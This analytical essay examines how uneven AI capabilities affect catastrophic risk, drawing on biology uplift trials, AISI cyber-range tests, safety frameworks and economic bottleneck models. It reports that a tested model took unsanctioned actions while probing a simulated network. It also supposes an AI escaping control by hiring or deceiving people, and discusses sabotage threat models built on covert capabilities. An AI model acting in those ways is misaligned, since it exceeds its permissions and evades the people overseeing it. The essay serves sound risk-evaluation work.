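| Joined the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer, was a serious obstacle, as was the hands-on work. The original analysis made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle because it credited 56 people with choosing the right materials, when many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Correcting this raises the success rate for the hands-on work from 21% to 41%.

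If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right materials and method, and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, because people who chose badly might also have been worse at lab work. Still, better advice alone could plausibly have made a large difference. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly written requests, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) likewise warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on people's inexperience in the lab, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*.

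A large effect in the lab might not raise the overall risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found that AI multiplied success by five, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. In a chain with everything else fixed, multiplying the success rate at one stage by five would multiply the total risk by five. The smaller predicted increase makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents or from people who already have the skills.

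### Simulated cyberattacks

Newer and more striking results come from computer security tests of advanced AI models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which an AI has to carry out an attack from start to finish. It also tests individual hacking skills, so its results can be used to compare how models do on each skill with how they do on a whole attack.

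AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges that test specific skills in isolation. On The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports higher success on single tasks than on full attacks. Mythos Preview completed the six longest single tasks in every attempt, while a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

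Small gains at each step could explain the improvement from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. If the 32 steps were equally hard, those results would mean success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step. But the steps probably weren't equally hard. The seven failed attempts in April got through about 18 steps on average, compared with the roughly 12 expected if every step were equally hard. That suggests the hardest steps came fairly late. Some of the improvement could also be luck, since each version had only ten attempts.

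The jump was much larger on AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, all tested with their cyber safeguards off. The numbers below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

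| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, already had many of the necessary skills. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security company Irregular, it solved all 22 medium and hard single-skill challenges at least once. It also solved 7 of 11 long scenarios, but only 19 of 197 challenges on real systems. A model can evidently do well on separate skills and still fail every attempt at a chain, and its successors can then succeed every time. According to Constantin, AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen before in its ranges. The older model may have failed because it didn't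 do these things, although the runs don't isolate their effect. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different prompts, so the true improvement may be smaller than the difference in scores.

The range also covers only part of a real attack. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network. No security team was watching, and the network was smaller than most companies'. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would also have to break into the network, withstand the defenders' response, and use control of it to do harm on a huge scale. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on real systems, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that it left most medium and hard challenges unsolved and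 solved none in the hardest category.

An unreliable attacker gains from trying again, and cost wouldn't prevent many retries. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 20 runs would come to about $3,400. Detection matters more, because each noisy failure gives defenders a chance to end the campaign. AISI's ranges don't measure detection well. Its April tests didn't penalise a model for actions that would have set off security alerts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on a separate set of open ranges, found that results varied a great deal from run to run and that the systems left warning signals when they faced defences.

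### When someone else supplies the missing skill

The argument that a weak skill keeps people safe assumes that nobody can make up for it. Coey's model of people and AI working together gives a sense of how much difference help could make. If each stage goes to whichever of them is better at it, with success rates hᵢ for the person and aᵢ for the AI, the chance of completing the chain is:

max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ)

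Suppose an AI succeeds at three stages with probabilities of 95%, 95% and 5%, and a person with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 80%. Alone, the AI completes the chain 4.5% of the time and the person 1.6%. Together they complete it 72% of the time.

Morris and colleagues treat a jagged AI's dependence on people as a source of safety. That is reasonable when those people are overseers who can refuse to help, but an accomplice wouldn't refuse. An AI trying to escape control might also hire or deceive someone who didn't know what the work was for. So a jagged system could be fairly safe alone but very dangerous with a partner who can do what it can't.

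The formula assumes that each stage goes to the right partner, so it gives the best case for the attacker. Coey notes that messy jobs are harder to divide this way. In the biology trial, people working with models often failed even at choosing materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, and they think this could explain why AI has seemed more useful to trained researchers. An expert who lacks one skill may therefore gain more from AI than a novice who lacks them all, but the trial provides no evidence about experts.

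Other software can also supply a capability that a model lacks. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that AI agents can increasingly run specialist biological design tools by themselves. This lets more people use some of those tools and lets experts test many more designs. GovAI also points to early cases in which AI directed experiments while people did the physical work. Evaluating one model alone would miss these combinations, which could also supply a skill that a developer had deliberately left out of a model.

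### Finding out which skill is missing

Evaluators who rely on a model lacking some skill need to know which skill it lacks, and its result on a whole chain often doesn't show that. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, before the test could measure its industrial hacking skills, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show a weakness in them. The newer version then completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

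Evaluators can avoid this by testing each stage from a correct starting point, whether or not the system could have reached it unaided. According to Thesis9, AISI plans a version of this for the next Zero Energy range, starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it. In the cloning task, evaluators could similarly give some novices the right materials and method and see how many could do the hands-on work.

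Stage-by-stage tests still depend on the evaluator identifying the chain correctly. An AI may reach the same goal in a way the evaluator left out, and several chains may lead to the same catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed that in AISI tests with live internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

### Little danger, then a great deal

Suppose four stages of a five-stage plan each have a 50% chance of success and the fifth has a 2% chance. The whole plan succeeds about 0.1% of the time. Raising the four stronger stages to 95% is a big advance, but it raises the plan's success rate to only 1.6%. If the fifth stage then rises to 90%, the plan succeeds 73% of the time. An evaluator who measured only the plan's overall success rate would have seen almost no progress until the fifth stage improved.

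Steady progress across all the stages can also look sudden. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, and tracks the length that AI models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In a simple model where failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour of work, the chance of finishing a task of length L is e^(−λL). Doubling the length at a fixed success rate means halving λ, which changes the chance of finishing any given task to its square root. A plan's chance of success would therefore rise from 1% to 10%, then 32%, then 56% in three doublings, or about 14 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend.

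This makes it harder to use the floor as a warning sign. Morris and colleagues call it a leading indicator, while Coey calls worst-case performance a lagging one, because by the time a very jagged system's weakest skill matches people's, its other skills are far ahead. Under the all-needed rule, the danger arrives as soon as the weakest skill reaches the required level, so waiting for that point gives no warning. Tracking how fast the weakest skill improves can give some warning, if evaluators know which skill it is and have a test that can detect progress well below the required level.

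Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in the jaggedness index may be an early sign of safety problems, because they mean that skill levels are diverging. But if danger needs every skill, a falling index with a rising average is more worrying, because the weak skills are catching up. The two-task example comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro shows this pattern.

Two plans with the same low success rate can also need very different amounts of help to succeed. A ten-stage plan with nine certain stages and one that works 1% of the time succeeds 1% of the time. A plan whose ten stages each work 63% of the time has about the same success rate. A capable accomplice could make the first plan almost certain to work by taking over its weak stage, but taking over one stage of the second plan would raise its chance only to 1.6%.

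## Danger that can arrive by any one of several routes

Lacking a skill makes an AI safe only if every way of causing a catastrophe requires that skill. An AI that can't run a long cyberattack might still help someone engineer a virus. A route is a set of capabilities that is enough to cause one kind of catastrophe, and an AI with every capability on a single route is dangerous even if it is weak at everything else.

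### Crucial capabilities

In his 2018 book chapter *Disjunctive scenarios of catastrophic AI risk*, Kaj Sotala argues that work on AI risk has concentrated too much on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. An AI could do enormous damage with only what he calls "crucial capabilities", and these could appear well before superintelligence. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects there are others. This is also a reply to people who dismiss superintelligence on the grounds that intelligence has many dimensions, since an AI would need to excel only on the ones that matter for doing harm.

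As with Carlsmith's sweet spot, how capable the AI has to be depends on the world's defences. It also depends on what the AI has access to. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without any superhuman ability, so an AI with enough access might need very little capability.

The required level of capability also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage" as enough power to dominate the world completely. Sotala uses a lower bar, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten human society with roughly ten million deaths or more. An AI that destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack would cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world. Meeting the lower bar takes fewer skills, because the AI doesn't have to keep power afterwards. The AI might also act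 before it is likely to win if it expects a rival AI to move first.

None of this shows that one narrow skill is enough to be dangerous. Sotala's argument is better evidence that there are several routes to danger than that any of them takes only a few steps. "Biological warfare", for example, includes planning, getting materials and laboratory work, and the trial of novices in a real laboratory showed how hard it is to complete even some of those steps.

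### One skill that produces the others

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes six cognitive "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system with only intelligence amplification could use it to improve itself until it had the other five. Bostrom thought other starting points might work too. For example, a system that excelled at strategizing might arrange for human programmers to concentrate on making it more intelligent.

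AI research is the main candidate for such a skill today, partly because the AI wouldn't have to trick anyone, since companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives a reason to watch AI research closely: automating it could speed up AI progress so much that every other threat in the policy develops very quickly.

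Suppose a route requires levels of 7 in biology and planning, and a system has 6 in biology, 3 in planning and 9 in AI research. The system can't take this route yet. If its research raises its other capabilities by one point every three months, biology reaches 7 in three months and planning in a year. If the research goes twice as fast, planning takes six months. Weak planning only delays the danger, so a system that starts out strong only in AI research may eventually meet all the route's requirements.

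That depends on AI research continuing to raise the weak skills. The research needs computing power and experiments as well as talent, and people can interrupt it. It also requires several different skills, so an AI that writes excellent code but chooses poor experiments may not be able to improve its own judgement. In that case, it can't start the process alone.

Anthropic considers its AI research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The rate is measured by results, so doubling it means making two years' progress in one. If algorithms and computing together normally improved ninefold in a year, they would have to improve about 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve that.

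In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model met neither condition. METR, which had access to private data, was less sure about the company's earlier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models in July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that the speed-up inside Anthropic was about 1.9 times, possibly up to 3. He rejects the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either.

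Outsiders can't easily settle this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. But a speed-up near 1.9 times would mean that AI research skill is already making the other capabilities arrive sooner, even though people still do part of the work.

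### The target's weak link and the attacker's

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Economic growth therefore won't speed up until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks involved, as in the growth model Jones built with Christopher Tonetti. But breaking one link can be enough for an attacker. Jones gives the example of a malicious person using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

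An attacker has an advantage when breaking any one part is enough. For example, if a system needs all 100 of its parts to work, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of breaking each one, the system survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In Jones's argument, the weak link is in the target, but the attacker's own chain of tasks has a weak link too. To damage a bank through one badly protected server, the attacker has to find the flaw, write code that exploits it, stay hidden and turn the access into damage. The attacker can choose which server to attack but can't skip any of those steps. A target with many weak points therefore gives the attacker more choices, but each attack still requires several skills.

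Against an AI with uneven capabilities, a backup that takes a different skill to defeat is worth more than a second copy of the same defence. If a bank keeps its records on two systems that run similar software, an attacker has to break into both, but the same hacking skill may work on each. If the bank also keeps paper records, destroying them would take a different ability, such as getting someone into the building.

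Defenders can also use an AI's software skills to find and repair flaws, which is a good reason to keep the "may" in Jones's conclusion. But defenders have to fix nearly all the serious flaws, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

### Routes and blocking sets

An attacker, whether a person or an AI, will pick the best route available, which means taking a maximum. Each route requires all of its skills, which means taking a minimum. The overall level of danger is therefore:

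D(c) = max over routes R of ( min over skills i in R of cᵢ )

This is the all-needed rule if there is only one route, and the any-one rule if every route consists of a single skill. Most realistic cases are in between.

A more detailed version scores each skill on a route as pass or fail and treats the route as open when the system passes them all. Defences can then affect each route separately. For example, better vaccines raise the level of biology required, and better bank security raises the level of hacking required.

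Suppose a system can become dangerous by combining planning with any one of hacking, biology or persuasion. A system that scores 9 in hacking, 8 in biology, 6 in persuasion and 2 in planning has a danger level of 2, because each of the three routes is only as strong as its weakest skill, which is planning. A system that scores 5 in all four skills has a danger level of 5, so it is more dangerous.

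A blocking set is a set of capabilities whose absence closes every route. Holding down planning closes all three routes, so {P} is a blocking set, and so is {A,B,C}. Holding down only planning lets people keep using the system's hacking, biology and persuasion skills for other things, but if planning improves, all three routes can open at once.

A fourth route, {A,B}, would need hacking and biology but not much planning, perhaps because the AI can break into an automated laboratory and use it directly. The uneven system has a level of 8 on this route, so adding the route raises its danger level from 2 to 8 even though the system hasn't changed. The even system stays at 5. If the danger threshold is 7, the new route moves the uneven system from safe to dangerous.

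| Routes | Minimal blocking sets | Danger of uneven system | Danger of even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A,P}, {B,P}, {C,P} | {P} and {A,B,C} | 2 | 5 |
| The same routes and {A,B} | {P,A}, {P,B} and {A,B,C} | 8 | 5 |

A blocking set is minimal if every skill in it is needed to close all the routes. Holding down planning closes the original three routes but leaves {A,B} open, so the developer also has to hold down hacking (A) or biology (B). A developer who does not hold down planning has to hold down A, B and C, because each forms a route with planning.

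The danger level can also be worked out from the blocking sets:

D(c) = min over blocking sets S of ( max over skills i in S of cᵢ )

The two formulas always give the same result. Danger is below a given level exactly when every route has a skill below that level. Those low skills together form a blocking set, and its highest member is also below the level. In the example with four routes, the highest scores in the three blocking sets are 9, 8 and 9, and the lowest of these is 8. The blocking-set version shows a developer the smallest change that would help. With planning already at 2, lowering biology from 8 to below 7 would be enough.

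Probabilities behave similarly. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of being good enough at planning and a 50% chance of being good enough at each of the other three skills, all independent. With the original three routes, the chance that at least one is open is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 9%. Adding the route {A,B} raises it to 31%. If a person supplies the planning, any one of the other three skills is enough, and the chance is 88%.

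An accomplice who can plan changes the combination rule from something close to "every capability is needed" to "any one capability is enough." Anyone who argues that a system is safe because it plans poorly needs to specify whether the argument covers misuse or only an AI acting alone.

### Routes that nobody has listed

If the developer in the example had never thought of the route {A,B}, the argument that poor planning keeps the system safe would have looked sound, and more careful tests of planning would have made it look even stronger. A blocking set fails to block an undiscovered route whenever it contains none of the skills that route requires.

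Larger blocking sets are harder to get past. {A,B,C} still works if {A,B} is found to be a route, and it would still work if a route needed only hacking. But holding down three skills reduces usefulness much more than holding down one, and even {A,B,C} fails if planning is enough by itself or if a route uses a skill that isn't on the list.

Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure that a system can't plan well enough, but only 90% sure that every route requires planning. The argument from poor planning can't justify more than 90% confidence that the system is safe. Better tests of planning wouldn't raise that limit, but searching for other routes might, and so might safeguards that work whichever route an attacker takes.

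Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this assumption explicit. Its August assessment of sabotage by misaligned AI examines specific pathways to harm and builds its argument from eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without people noticing. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Stating the second claim separately is good practice because the first is much less reassuring if some pathway doesn't require secrecy. The argument also includes claims about the models' goals and about mitigations, so it doesn't depend only on the models lacking covert capabilities. These other claims became more important the following month, when Anthropic found somewhat stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.1.

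### From tripwires to safety frameworks

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that should each trigger strong protections, with developers delaying their work if the protections weren't ready:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
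- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
- automating or dramatically speeding up AI research

Any one of the six is enough to trigger the protections. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing over $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing over $10 billion, even after society had responded. Fraud might not qualify, because early incidents could lead banks to invest in better detection before losses grew too large.

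Karnofsky pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that evaluators could run in practice. In one such test, an AI would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Since limit evals are expensive, evaluators can start with cheaper tests of prerequisites. Failing a prerequisite test is evidence that an AI lacks the tripwire capability.

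This applies the all-needed rule within a single threat, and it holds only if the skill is a prerequisite. An AI that fails a test of laboratory troubleshooting may still be dangerous if its user is good at troubleshooting, or if another method requires less of it.

The frameworks companies used in 2026 have the same structure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, sets four thresholds, each with its own safeguards.

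| Threshold | What crosses it |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use one |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | AI that can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deception |
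| Automated research | AI that can replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work |

An AI that crosses any one of the four thresholds needs the safeguards for that threshold, regardless of how it does on the other three. Each threshold usually has several conditions. The threshold for misaligned AI requires reliance, access, autonomy and deception together, and the first two depend on what people do. A developer can therefore block that route by withholding access, although this would also make the AI less useful for the developer's research.

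Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a single domain can trigger safeguards by itself, as cybersecurity recently did. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model at that level, and the company required stronger safeguards before releasing it. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August and that its new monitoring added about 20% to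 computing costs.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels". One in the 2024 version, which Karnofsky quotes, was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. This level covers only one kind of danger, so a model could reach it while being harmless in every other domain.

A model that crosses one of these companies' thresholds hasn't necessarily crossed the danger threshold as defined here, because the company then applies safeguards meant to prevent that. Some safeguards limit who can use a skill. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable, the version for the general public, has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. A user who gets around those safeguards can use the skills, because the model still has them.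 Restrictions on public users also don't protect against a misaligned model inside the company.

The companies disagree about which dangers to list. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, although the company tests for that ability and restricts it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. At least one of those two companies has probably misjudged how dangerous persuasion is, and a developer that leaves out a real route to danger will have no threshold for detecting when a model gets there.

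### Anthropic's biology threshold in 2026

Anthropic's judgements about biological weapons show how much can depend on a missing skill. The company treats its recent top models as having crossed the lower threshold, which covers known types of weapon, but not the higher one, which covers novel weapons. It revised the higher threshold in May to better match the threat of concern (Anthropic, 2026).

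The higher threshold assumes that the AI has capable partners, so it only has to supply what they lack. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, trying to make a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The AI crosses the threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

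In June, Anthropic decided Mythos 5 hadn't crossed this threshold, but called it "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and named the skills it lacked. The model's new ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, it misjudged how reliable its technical claims were, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

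The tests support that description fairly well. Biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert had yet given any model a 4, which means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Participants said that the model kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.

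Other results suggest that a lack of specialist expertise is becoming less of a barrier. In an exercise Anthropic describes, five teams had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists, and all of them had help from the model and from people skilled at using it. The specialists did slightly better on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was spotting small technical problems, such as a conflict between resistance genes that the model had missed.

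The exercise suggests that a lack of specialist knowledge is no longer much of an obstacle to planning, and that safety depends more on the model's poor judgement. But it was small and dealt with a defensive problem, so it doesn't show that generalists could make a weapon. Users who know how to challenge the model can make up for some of its poor judgement. Anthropic found that such users often caught the model's errors, while others carried them forward.

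The November tests of Mythos 5.2 had similar results, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's report. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged what was new and which details mattered. Anthropic again decided that the model hadn't crossed the higher threshold.

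Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that these tests would reveal it in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* likewise finds that most of the September decision depends on the model's failures of judgement, ideas and calibration in exercises with people. These failures are hard to measure, and a better prompt or human partner could change the result without a new model.

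Anthropic restricted access to advanced biology research skills in both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, even though it judged that neither had crossed the higher threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making such steps systematic by setting warning levels based on how far an AI has reduced the bottlenecks in making a weapon. These levels suit a threat that needs every skill, because overall success rates give little warning of it. But they would need to cover each known route, since progress on a bottleneck in one route may be weak evidence of progress on another.

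Poor judgement also appears to be partly why these models remain below the AI research threshold. Anthropic said in September that Mythos 5.1 wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially the more senior ones, whose work presumably includes deciding which projects are worth doing. If poor judgement limits models' ability both to develop novel weapons and to automate research, a single advance in judgement could bring a model close to both thresholds.

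## Research output limited by its weakest part

Research involves choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code and interpreting the results, so poor judgement can hold it back even when an AI is excellent at everything else. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than people shortens only one of these steps. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup.

Let a project take one unit of time, and let s be the share of that time that AI can shorten. If AI does that share of the work k times faster, it takes s/k, while the rest still takes 1 − s. The new total is (1 − s) + s/k, so:

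speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose coding takes 80% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 10 times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Making coding 100 times faster would make the project about 4.8 times faster, and even instant coding would make it only 5 times faster, because the other fifth of the work takes as long as before.

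This speed-up is a weighted harmonic mean of the two speeds, 1 and k, so it is a power mean with an exponent of −1. It is less strict than the minimum because the law assumes that people can move the time they save to the remaining work. A researcher working alone can do that, but a team of eight programmers and two people who choose the experiments may not be able to, because the programmers may be bad at choosing experiments. If they are, and the other two are already fully occupied, instant coding won't raise the team's output.

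### Weak links in a whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to economic growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In one of their examples, AI does everything software now does, with infinite productivity, and the economy becomes only about 2% richer.

Their model combines tasks using a constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs, K and L, it is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

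This is a weighted power mean with exponent ρ. Economists usually describe it by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. An elasticity of 0 gives the minimum, an elasticity of 1 gives a weighted geometric mean, and an infinite elasticity gives the weighted sum.

When ρ is negative, the term for an input shrinks towards zero as the input grows without limit. Output then depends only on the remaining terms. If the unlimited input originally accounted for a share s of costs, the remaining terms made up 1 − s of the sum, so output can rise at most by a factor of:

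(1 − s)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −1, this limit is 1/(1 − s), as in Amdahl's law. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1), unlimited software output gives a gain of 2%. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain is less than 1%. They also consider unlimited output of cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy. The gain is then about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 (the paper gives 18%) and 50% at 0.5.

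These examples assume that everything else stays the same, so nobody moves from software to other work, and unlimited software doesn't help anyone invent anything. The model also assumes that the list of tasks is fixed, that every task is essential, and that machines and people can replace each other completely within a task.

Some evidence supports the low elasticity. Most of the estimates Jones and Tonetti cite for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. They also note that the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. With a low elasticity, that share should fall when computers become abundant but the work around them doesn't.

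Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth when automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even unlimited output on 95% of tasks would raise total output only 3.6-fold if output on the other 5% stayed the same.

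Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, even though companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI improving itself, and it has no digital workers whose numbers could grow quickly. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects general-purpose robots around the end of the decade.

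These replies mostly dispute how long the weak links will last, which the elasticity doesn't determine. The software example is also a poor guide to AI research, where coding takes up far more than 2% of the work. If coding's share is 80%, the same formula gives a limit of 2 at an elasticity of 0.3 and 5 at 0.5.

### Labour and compute in AI research

Tom Davidson applied the constant-elasticity function to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The inputs are cognitive labour, from people or AI, and compute, the computing power that experiments need. The output is the pace of progress in AI software. With equal weights, fixed compute and an exponent of −0.2, unlimited labour can multiply the pace by at most 0.5^(−5) = 32.

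The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent, but the gain from a moderate increase in labour doesn't:

| Exponent ρ | Elasticity σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

Davidson reports that economic estimates of the exponent range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The research organisation Epoch AI used −0.4 as an example. Davidson thinks the exponent for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that economists usually estimate it from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster.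 He also finds the lower ceilings on progress implausible, because he doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers would make progress less than ten times faster.

That last argument rests on intuition, but in two others he describes ways around the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. There may also be several methods of improving AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments or building better tools around existing models, and researchers can use whichever needs the least compute. As with routes to catastrophe, each method has its own weak link, but only one has to work.

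A sceptic could reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that more efficient algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Davidson answers that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade because training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute.

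Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, that ratio should rise a lot.

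Their two estimates conflict. When they measured compute directly, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, so each can easily replace the other and a shortage of one puts no ceiling on output. When they instead measured the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that the scarcer input determines output.

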